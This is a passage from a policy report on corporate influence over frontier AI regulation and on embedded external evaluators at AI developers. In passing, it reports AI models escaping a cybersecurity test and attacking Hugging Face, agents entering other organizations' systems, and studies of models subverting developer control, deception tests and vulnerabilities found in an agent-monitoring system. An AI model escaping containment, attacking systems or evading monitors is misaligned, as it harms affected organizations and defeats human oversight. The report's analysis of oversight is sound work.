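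Earlier research that Tran and colleagues review found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules, even though anyone can comment. Another study they review, of 854 federal rules, found that about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came without any change to the binding text. An agency may discuss a company's comment at length to defend its decision in court, so a mention isn't evidence that the company influenced the decision.

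### Where the evidence agrees and where it clashes

The interviews, the news coding and the hearings all suggest that companies influence the terms of the debate. People whose expertise officials respect constantly tell them that rules threaten innovation. The agreement among these sources is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be, because Wei and colleagues gave their interviewees a table of mechanisms from the research on capture, and Birhane and colleagues took their patterns partly from the same kind of research. Some of the interviewees had probably also formed their opinions by reading the news.

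More than half of the interviews raised information management, while Tran and colleagues found that businesses cited less evidence than others did. Both findings can be right if companies mostly share what they know in private. Public comments are the easiest channel to study, but they also give a developer the least advantage, because universities and advocacy groups can write just as much. In a meeting, the developer may be the only participant who has seen the test results. Kalla and Broockman's experiment with congressional offices suggests that some groups get such meetings more easily than others.

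The sources disagree more sharply about how much capture has already happened. Most of the experts in early 2024 saw none, whereas Birhane and colleagues found hundreds of instances in articles from 2023 onward. This is mainly because they define capture differently. If capture requires a harmful change in policy, the news study's count is too high, but if it includes attempts to change how people talk about regulation, the experts were probably too strict. The stricter definition is better for deciding whether a regulator has failed, because the broader one would include any industry that tries to influence public discussion of its regulation.

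The spending evidence is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that a few companies dominate policy. A rich industry has become much more politically active, but its most expensive election campaigns went badly and its leading firms funded opposing sides. Anthropic and the donors to Leading the Future have opposite views on how strict regulation should be, and legislators have heard both. The two sides may still have similar views on how much developers should have to disclose or who should inspect them, and lobbying reports and election results would not show such agreement.

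## How AI bills and rules changed after companies intervened

Successive drafts of a law sometimes show whether a company got the wording it wanted, which spending reports can't do. Legislatures publish each version of a bill, and companies often put their requests in letters that become public, so anyone can compare what a company asked for with the text before and after the request.

A bill changing in the way a company requested doesn't prove that the company caused the change. Legislators may have made it to satisfy someone else, to avoid a veto, or because an accident or an expert report changed their minds. The case for influence is stronger when the change is specific, comes soon after the request and has no other obvious supporter. Even then, it is capture only if the public is worse off. Any measure of companies' influence also has to count the requests that were refused.

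### California's two attempts

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against critical harm, such as a cyberattack that did at least $500 million of damage. In July, Anthropic wrote that it would support the bill only if legislators changed it. The company wanted them to remove a proposed state agency for frontier models and to let the state penalize companies mainly for causing a disaster rather than for taking poor precautions. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so officials might require the wrong ones.

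A committee largely granted both requests in August. The attorney general could still go to court over an imminent threat, but could no longer fine a company for careless practices that had done no harm. Wiener's office said the amendments responded to Anthropic but did not include everything it had asked for. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

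The wording and timing make this a clear case of influence, but it is debatable whether the public lost. Under the amended bill, a reckless company could avoid fines as long as it happened to cause no harm, which is a poor way to prevent rare disasters. However, academics, venture capitalists and members of Congress had also criticized the bill, and Wiener needed votes.

OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill after the concessions, while Elon Musk supported it even though it would have covered xAI. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it applied to models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener.

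| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train, and of some costly modified versions | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with yearly revenue over $500 million |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and be able to shut the model down | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
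| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Highest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

For a model that took $1 billion of computing power to train, the highest fine for a first violation fell from $100 million to $1 million under SB 53. A developer that could save $5 million by violating the law once would have little financial reason to obey it, even if it expected to be caught.

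Newsom's veto message doesn't explain these differences. He said he was worried about smaller models, but SB 53 still selects models by computing power, and it does even less about smaller ones because its revenue test exempts more companies.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after the veto, recommended a policy of "trust but verify" and took no position on any bill. SB 53 includes the transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections that the report favored, but not the third-party checks. Wiener's July 2025 draft had required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators deleted that requirement in early September, days before Anthropic endorsed the bill. Technology companies had fought similar audits elsewhere, so this deletion is the change most likely to reflect their influence. But Wiener also had good reason to avoid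 a second veto, and the public record doesn't show who asked for the deletion.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, writing that it would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier developers already followed. OpenAI had asked Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European rules in place of state ones. The final law allows this only for incident reports, and only if the federal rules are at least as strict. Meta set up a California super PAC in August 2025 to support candidates who favored lighter regulation, and called SB 53 a positive step after Newsom signed it.

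New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. They also removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The technology industry had lobbied against the original bill, but Hochul also wanted to match California, and President Trump had just ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. New York's law still differed from California's, which the industry had already accepted, because it kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created a new oversight office.

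*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares state bills from across the country through June 2026 and concludes that the strictest failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Companies' influence could explain this pattern, but so could legislators' caution. Legislators who know little about a new technology may prefer to require what several companies have already shown to be possible.

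### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, regulated uses of AI, such as hiring and medical devices, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. In 2022, as other EU institutions began to consider covering these models, OpenAI told officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. As OpenAI had hoped, the European Parliament's 2023 text did not classify general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves, but it put new duties on their developers.

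In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding duties for general-purpose AI models. The French developer Mistral had lobbied against binding duties, and one of its advisers, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister. Despite support from three of the EU's largest governments, the companies lost on the main question, because the final law made duties binding. All developers of general-purpose models must document them and adopt a copyright policy. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

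The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that explains how to comply, gave companies another chance to influence the details. Independent experts led the drafting and took comments from about 1,000 participants. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* treats this process as a reason to rely on the code when interpreting the law. Campaign groups complained that developers had their own workshops with the drafters.

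The first draft, in November 2024, listed six serious risks that developers of the largest models would have to assess. The final version, in July 2025, listed four. It no longer listed large-scale discrimination or the automation of AI research separately, though developers must still look for risks beyond the four. Companies had complained that the drafts went further than the law, which gave the drafters a legitimate reason to shorten the list. Leaving out the automation of AI research now looks like a mistake, since by June 2026 Anthropic was itself asking governments to regulate it.

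Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed all of it. Meta must still comply with the AI Act and show in some other way that it does.

In the same month, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The Commission refused, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect that August. But in November the Commission proposed to delay and simplify other parts of the law. In 2026 the EU moved the deadline for most high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027.

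Companies that use AI in hiring or lending wanted a 24-month delay and got 16 months. The change helped frontier developers much less, because their own duties stayed on schedule, and so did the Commission's power to enforce them from August 2026. The delay also had other causes: the technical standards that companies needed were late, European leaders were worried about competitiveness, and the US government was pressing the EU to loosen its digital rules. The EU also tightened the law in one respect, with a ban on certain sexual content that *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) dates to December 2, 2026.

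### Preemption in Congress

In the United States, large AI companies' most persistent request has been preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. The case for it is reasonable, since complying with 50 sets of rules is expensive and a model is the same in every state. But if the national law is weak or missing, preemption leaves the public with less protection than before.

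In early 2025, OpenAI, Google and Meta asked the White House for federal preemption of state AI laws. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* found that Microsoft and Anthropic did not mention preemption in their submissions, and that Amazon complained about a patchwork of rules without asking for preemption outright. In May, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, with no federal rules to replace them. A group that Meta had backed with tens of millions of dollars bought advertising to support the moratorium, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

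Supporters then tried to add preemption to a defense bill and failed again in December, which Insurance Journal (2025) called a letdown for Meta, OpenAI and Google. The companies had money, a sympathetic president and a friendly majority in both houses, but they lost twice on a question that state officials, child-safety groups and many Republicans cared about.

In 2026 supporters of preempting state AI laws offered federal rules in exchange. According to LawAI, Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption. Lori Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced how good its Mythos model was at finding security flaws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that their draft, the Great American AI Act, appeared in June and would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three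 years. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) describes opposition to the bill from industry, civil society and labor groups.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its own federal blueprint in the same week and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. The blueprint can't explain the draft's contents, because the draft had already taken months to negotiate, but earlier private conversations might.

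Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a post by the Canary Institute, compares the two texts. The new bill cut the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours. It covered any developer that trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, whereas the draft had exempted companies with little revenue. It let the Commerce Department shut down a model in an emergency and narrowed preemption to transparency, audits and incident reports. But it dropped the draft's whistleblower protections.

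Most of these changes made the bill stricter. An obvious public reason was that OpenAI models had escaped from a cybersecurity test in July and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The removal of the whistleblower protections is harder to explain. Companies might have wanted it, but the sponsors also cut most of the rest of a 269-page draft and may have removed the protections as part of that. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) welcomed the new version but asked for further amendments.

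### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. A spokesperson said the bill represented a framework the company had promoted since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* summarizes that framework, so readers can compare the company's public and private requests with the main bill.

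| | Anthropic's framework, June | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Government and industry set standards for them | Licensed organizations assess the largest developers, and somewhat smaller ones need a yearly audit | Evaluators register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| Stopping a dangerous model | The government can block or deter its release, with safeguards against abuse | The Commerce Secretary can suspend it for 45 days, then for 90 | The Commerce Department must first persuade a federal court |
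| State laws | Congress should override them only with a law at least as strong as the framework | Overrides laws on transparency, audits and incident reports | Overrides the same kinds of law and stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

The June framework also had a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that a company could not choose the most lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The October draft had no such system. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that a developer could pay its evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. The Gujarat audits suggest that this safeguard is too weak, because a developer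 could still replace a strict evaluator.

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the journalist Shakeel Hashim objects most strongly to the bill's rules for blocking a model. A court would give no deference to the Commerce Department or the evaluator. It would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not require it to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

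Both bills contain some features that sound like concessions to industry. They allow emergency action only for catastrophic risks, with thresholds of about 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and make the Commerce Department the only federal agency that can take it. Hashim also says Anthropic's draft has better provisions on security and automated AI research.

A defensible reason for involving a court is that a judge could stop officials from suspending a model to punish its maker. Hashim writes that a "capricious" executive branch has targeted Anthropic. But the FRONTIER Act addresses the same danger by letting the government act first and then prove its case at a fast hearing. The risk of political abuse also doesn't justify letting evaluators certify themselves.

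Anthropic's framework suggested that governments could start with lighter rules and tighten them as evaluators gained experience. The October draft did not let the Commerce Department do this, because the department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Only Congress could have made the rules stricter. Under the test Anthropic set in June, a law weaker than the framework should not have overridden state laws.

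After several days of criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and Congress has passed neither bill. The draft is therefore evidence of what Anthropic wanted. So far, the company has had less effect on the law than public criticism has had on its request, and the public could criticize the draft only because someone leaked it.

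### An antitrust exemption for safety

American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to limit competition. AI companies say this makes it risky for them to cooperate on safety, but "cooperation" can mean several things:

- **Warning each other about attacks.** Roll Call notes that a 2015 law already lets companies share cyber threat information without antitrust liability. Mills reports that a bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would add a narrow exemption for AI companies sharing information about threats, including distillation, the copying of a model by training another on its outputs.
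- **Agreeing on safety standards.** Competitors in many industries write technical standards together, and the main danger is that they will write them to suit themselves. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are reportedly planning a standards body, which critics fear would leave out smaller companies and developers of open-weight models.
- **Agreeing to slow down.** In most industries this would be an ordinary cartel, since the companies would be agreeing to offer customers less than they otherwise would.

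Amodei asked for help with the last two in his September 12 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of AI progress, and acknowledged that some of this would need government support. He suggested that officials either mediate the discussions or grant a narrow waiver for them. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, replied that the companies wanted to "form a cartel", according to The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026). The chief executive of Cohere, a smaller developer, made a similar complaint.

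The cartel charge deserves serious attention because the companies would profit from a slowdown even if it did nothing for safety. If the leading developers all agreed to cut their computing budgets for research and training by a quarter, a company with OpenAI's 2025 budget of roughly $8 billion would save about $2 billion a year without having to fear that a rival would overtake it in the meantime.

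A government could get the benefits of a slowdown without a private agreement by setting the limit itself. Companies would comply with a public rule that rivals and consumer groups could comment on beforehand and officials could change. Hanley and Rao reject the exemption but still see a need for safety talks and propose a way to structure them. An exemption would weaken yardstick comparison, which works only if the firms don't coordinate. Any exemption should at least require companies to publish what they agree.

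### Companies that ask for regulation

Amodei argues in his essay that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack showed how badly a more capable group of AI agents could behave. Altman and Musk responded favorably. By December the journalists Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen were writing that Anthropic and OpenAI were begging for limits. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quotes them and adds that the companies may want to protect their market position.

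Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei means what he writes but describes his plan as "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic", since it would require rivals to adopt testing that Anthropic already does. Karpf would rather see the Federal Trade Commission enforce existing law more aggressively. The columnist Timothy Carney objects to the word "capture" because he thinks big business originated the rules (Carney, 2026, *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*). The definition of capture used here for AI policy includes drafting a harmful rule as well as distorting one later.

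The columnist Erick Erickson argues in The Alpena News that audits burden startups more than large companies, because an audit costs about the same whatever a company's size. Liability would cost Anthropic more, he argues, because it grows with the harm a product does, and he points out that the essay doesn't mention it. This criticism of the essay is fair, but it fits Anthropic's longer record less well, because in 2024 the company asked California to rely on penalties after a disaster instead of on rules beforehand.

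Defenders of regulation reply that the danger is the same whoever warns about it. OpenAI's models did attack another company, and its competitors' motives don't affect whether that could happen again. Defenders add that opponents of regulation have their own reasons to talk about capture. Sacks accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy in October 2025, weeks after the company endorsed SB 53. He was then working in the White House, which wanted to override state AI laws. A developer that would lose money under a rule has as much reason to call it capture as a rival that would gain has to call it a safety measure. The text of a proposal can sometimes settle the argument when accusations about motives can't.

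### Four ways to test a proposal

The first test of a company's proposal is whether it would cost rivals more than the company itself. If audits and reports cost $10 million a year, they would take about 0.015% of Anthropic's revenue, at its rate in the third quarter of 2026, but 2% of the revenue of a company with $500 million. SB 53 partly avoids this problem by exempting smaller companies from most duties, and the FRONTIER Act reserves its most demanding assessments for about five developers. Lawfare notes that startups dispute whether revenue thresholds spare them. Companies just above a threshold may be in the hardest position, because they have the same duties as the largest companies but much less revenue.

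Who gains from a limit on the pace of AI development depends on its details. If every company had to work at half speed, a rival three months behind would need six months to reach the leader's present level, so the leader would keep its advantage for longer. If the limit applied only to capabilities beyond today's best models, rivals could catch up at full speed, and the limit would mainly slow the leader.

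Another test is whether the proposal would replace something stricter. SB 53 replaced nothing, because California had no such law. The 2025 moratorium would have replaced state laws with no rules. Anthropic's October draft was competing with a stronger bill, and Hashim argues that stronger state laws were also coming. A federal law that preempts state laws should also be compared with the laws that states would probably have passed later, since it can be stricter than today's state laws but weaker than those of two years from now.

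It also helps to know whether independent experts support the proposal. They were divided over SB 1047, which the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed and Fei-Fei Li opposed. Anthropic's October draft got a much worse reception, with criticism from safety advocates who share many of the company's stated aims. But independence can be hard to establish. Erickson notes that some of Anthropic's investors also fund AI safety groups, so support from those groups is weaker evidence than their criticism. Support would be more convincing from people who held the same opinion before the company existed, or from groups that usually disagree with each other.

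A proposal is more credible if it would burden its sponsor. SB 53 required little that Anthropic wasn't already doing. It makes a company follow its published safety framework, but the company can rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer can therefore abandon a promise as long as it does so publicly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, called for laws that would require embedded evaluators and limit how fast AI can improve itself. Those laws could delay Anthropic's own products, so they would bind the company far more than SB 53 does.

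A company can pass all four tests insincerely by supporting a strict bill that it expects to fail. Its position a few days before a close vote is therefore better evidence of sincerity than an essay. Anthropic's qualified support for SB 1047 meets that standard reasonably well, since Newsom had not yet decided whether to sign the bill. A sincere company can also fail a test, because a rule that suits it may still be the best one available.

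### Where the companies disagree

The largest developers took different sides on SB 1047, the 2025 moratorium and the EU's code, so speaking of a single industry interest is misleading. Their disagreements helped supporters of regulation. When trade groups told California that SB 53 was unworkable, Wiener could point to a leading developer that endorsed it. The frontier developers have not agreed on whether to have AI safety laws at all, so on that question they have lacked the common goal that Olson's theory assumes.

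Leading developers have disagreed less about what the laws should contain. None of them made audits or large fines a condition of supporting SB 53, and Anthropic endorsed the bill even though it included neither. Companies that had resisted the bill then accepted it with little complaint. The provisions most likely to disappear are therefore those that no developer wants, such as high penalties and auditors that developers can't choose.

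Even that agreement is not permanent. Less than a year after SB 53 became law without requiring audits, Anthropic publicly asked Congress to require independent evaluation, and by September OpenAI had promised to admit outside evaluators too. In the meantime, both companies had seen AI agents attack or enter other organizations' systems. They may also have preferred choosing their own evaluators to having the government send inspectors.

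## Who inspects frontier AI companies, and on whose terms

Most of the inspectors now working inside frontier developers come from private organizations that the developers chose. Government testing bodies in the United States and Britain need the developers' consent, and only the European Union's can demand access. These terms affect what inspectors can find out, what they can tell the public and whether anyone has to act on a bad result.

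### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for AI in general. *AISN #83*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), lists six signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which also train large models, are not among them.

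The accord has four layers: technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by a company's board. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes it as voluntary, with scope for federal legislation later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

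The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed to some on December 3 after meeting the administration's AI task force. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

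Each company hires its own auditor, so a company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on December 31 that gives the auditor little access. The accord sets no penalty for missing the deadline. The Federal Trade Commission has sometimes treated a broken public promise as deception, mostly in privacy cases, but it would be hard to show that a company had broken a promise this vague.

A company's promise of an internal team is also weak, because the company can dissolve the team. In 2023 OpenAI created a team to work on controlling very capable AI and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later.

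### METR's staff at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its own arrangement two weeks after signing the accord. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems, now has six employees working in Anthropic's offices. They have company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that it can't veto METR's conclusions.

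On November 5, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The speedup matters because AI that improves itself could become dangerous faster than anyone can respond. The evaluators say they could freely share their main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

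METR was allowed to disclose these redactions and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. That is much better than silent editing. Still, METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion. Readers can't see that evidence and have to rely on METR's judgment.

The chair of the British House of Commons committee that covers business and technology asked Anthropic for an unredacted copy of the report, but the company declined, citing commercial sensitivity. In a letter of December 4, the chair asked for a confidential copy by December 11, arguing that a reason to withhold material from the public does not justify withholding it from a committee (Byrne, 2026).

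Anthropic's other evaluators include SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is far too large to need Anthropic's money, but it has a reason to want Claude to look safe, because in December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic to sell services based on Claude and train about 30,000 of its staff to use the model.

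### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations, each with a separate task:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models try to subvert their developers' control and whether anyone would notice.
- **METR** will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far, including failures that the company's own tests missed.
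- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing the quality of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behavior.
- **Goodfire**, a company that analyzes the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

These terms are narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must approve the staff Transluce sends.

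Access to employees is limited too. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone at the company who contacts them and is not on a pre-approved list. The researcher Sydney Von Arx told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

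In the Boeing case, the most useful evidence was in emails and in the private doubts of employees who never contacted the regulator. An assessor who can't read messages and mostly talks to approved staff could miss similar evidence. Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal.

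OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides time for the company to respond to assessors' findings before publication. Some delay is reasonable, because publishing a flaw in a safeguard before the company fixes it could help attackers. But the delay could also leave a worrying result unpublished until after a model's release.

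The most serious restriction concerns models that OpenAI uses internally but has not released. Transluce will have access to at least one but can't publish any results about it. Many of the most worrying risks arise before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Transluce may therefore learn about such a danger and have to leave it out of its public report.

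As partial remedies, Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI said in 2024 that this committee could delay a release. The committee is more independent than management, but it is still part of the organization under review.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the evaluation's limits publicly an essential part of the agreement. That right gives readers some protection, because if Apollo reports that it could not answer two of its four questions because OpenAI withheld records, they don't have to read the report as a finding that there were no problems.

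### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic's announcement and Amodei's September essay compare embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. The comparison describes the daily work well. Like METR's team, a resident bank examiner works on site for long periods, reads internal records and learns how the company operates.

Bank examiners have a very different legal position from those who inspect frontier AI companies. Examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises American national banks, can inspect all of a bank's affairs and question its staff under oath. Obstructing them is a crime. If they find a dangerous practice, the agency can order the bank to stop. The bank can't dismiss them, and the fees it pays for supervision are compulsory and don't depend on the result.

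Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. That is right about legal authority. Gyges also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accounting firm with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

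METR can publish its findings, which gives it one advantage over bank examiners. Bank examination reports are confidential by law, so depositors rarely learn what supervisors thought of a bank until it fails. Publicity is the only penalty METR can impose, but it can hurt a company whose customers and staff care about safety.

Legal powers don't prevent examiners from getting too close to a bank, either. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review its supervision before the financial crisis. Beim found that its staff deferred too much to the banks. One person he interviewed reported seeing capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Evaluators who share an office, a profession and a circle of friends with AI researchers seem at least as vulnerable to this kind of cultural capture. The Comptroller's office rotates the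 heads of its large-bank teams about every five years, a practice that evaluators of AI companies could copy.

### What governments can do themselves

The United States, Britain and the EU each have a public body that can test frontier models:

- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, replaced the AI Safety Institute in 2025. Congress had set aside up to $10 million for the institute in 2024. CAISI also tests models under voluntary agreements.
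- Britain's AI Security Institute had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. It also depends on developers' consent.
- The EU's AI Office had more than 125 employees in 2025, many of whom worked on other subjects, such as promoting the use of AI. It is part of the European Commission, which can demand documents, evaluate a model with or without the developer's cooperation, and appoint outside experts to help.

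The Next Web reports that an early draft of a US presidential order would have required 90 days of testing before release, but under the version Trump signed in June 2026, companies are asked to submit models voluntarily 30 days before release.

These budgets are small compared with those of the companies. The British institute's budget was about $88 million, roughly 1% of what OpenAI probably spent in 2025 on computing power for research and training. The ordinary federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year, and the British institute advertised salaries of up to about £145,000 in 2025. That year Anthropic commonly advertised research jobs at more than $300,000, not counting shares.

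The developers don't regularly publish how many people they employ on safety, so outsiders can't precisely compare the size of their safety teams with that of government teams. But the developers' teams have better access than any government team. They can examine a model while it is being trained, whereas CAISI and the British institute usually have to ask for access.

Government inspectors are not clearly better funded than charities. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. That is seven times what Congress set aside for CAISI's predecessor in 2024, although METR may spend it over several years. Governments also draw on the same small group of experts. METR lists the British institute among its funders and earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the EU's AI Office.

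### The arrangements side by side

| Arrangement | Who chooses the inspector | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who can block publication | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors under the White House Accord | The company | The company, in the absence of any public fund | The company and its auditor, with no common standard yet | The company, unless its contract says otherwise | The company |
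| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic provides workspace and equipment | METR, within the access Anthropic allows | Anthropic can redact but not veto | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's assessors | OpenAI | Varies; Transluce and METR take no payment from OpenAI | OpenAI and each assessor | OpenAI can seek redactions and delay, and can bar results on internal models in Transluce's case | OpenAI, including a committee of its foundation's board |
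| CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute | The government | Taxpayers | The government and the developer, by agreement | The government, and the developer for confidential material | The developer; neither body can order a halt |
| The EU's AI Office | The Commission | Taxpayers | The Commission | The Commission, which must protect trade secrets | The Commission can restrict or recall a model in the EU |
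| Resident bank examiners | The regulator | Banks, through compulsory fees | The regulator | The regulator; reports are confidential | The regulator can order a bank to end a dangerous practice |
| Boeing's representatives | Boeing, with a say for the FAA since 2020 | Boeing | The FAA, after agreeing on a plan with Boeing | Not applicable; findings go to Boeing and the FAA | The FAA |
| Gujarat's auditors after the reform | The regulator, at random | A central pool | The regulator | Not applicable; reports go to the regulator | The regulator can close a plant |

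The private arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI handle the problem of payment better than any other. METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from frontier developers' employees, although it makes extensive use of free access to the companies' models. But neither METR nor OpenAI's assessors work under anything like Gujarat's random assignment or surprise checks.

Boeing's representatives were less independent than METR in almost every respect, since Boeing employed them. But the FAA could refuse to certify a plane if it learned of a problem. Unless someone with that power receives an inspector's findings, the company alone decides what to do about them. In the United States, no public body automatically receives METR's full findings about Anthropic.

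### The case for private inspection

Private inspectors can start quickly. Amodei promised embedded evaluators on September 12, and METR's team was at work by October 15. The EU took more than three years to turn the first draft of the AI Act into law, and another year to finish the code that explains how to comply with it.

Some private inspectors also have unusual expertise. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported that a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with an employee of Redwood Research, also found new vulnerabilities. These results are good because they are specific and neither company had found the flaws itself.

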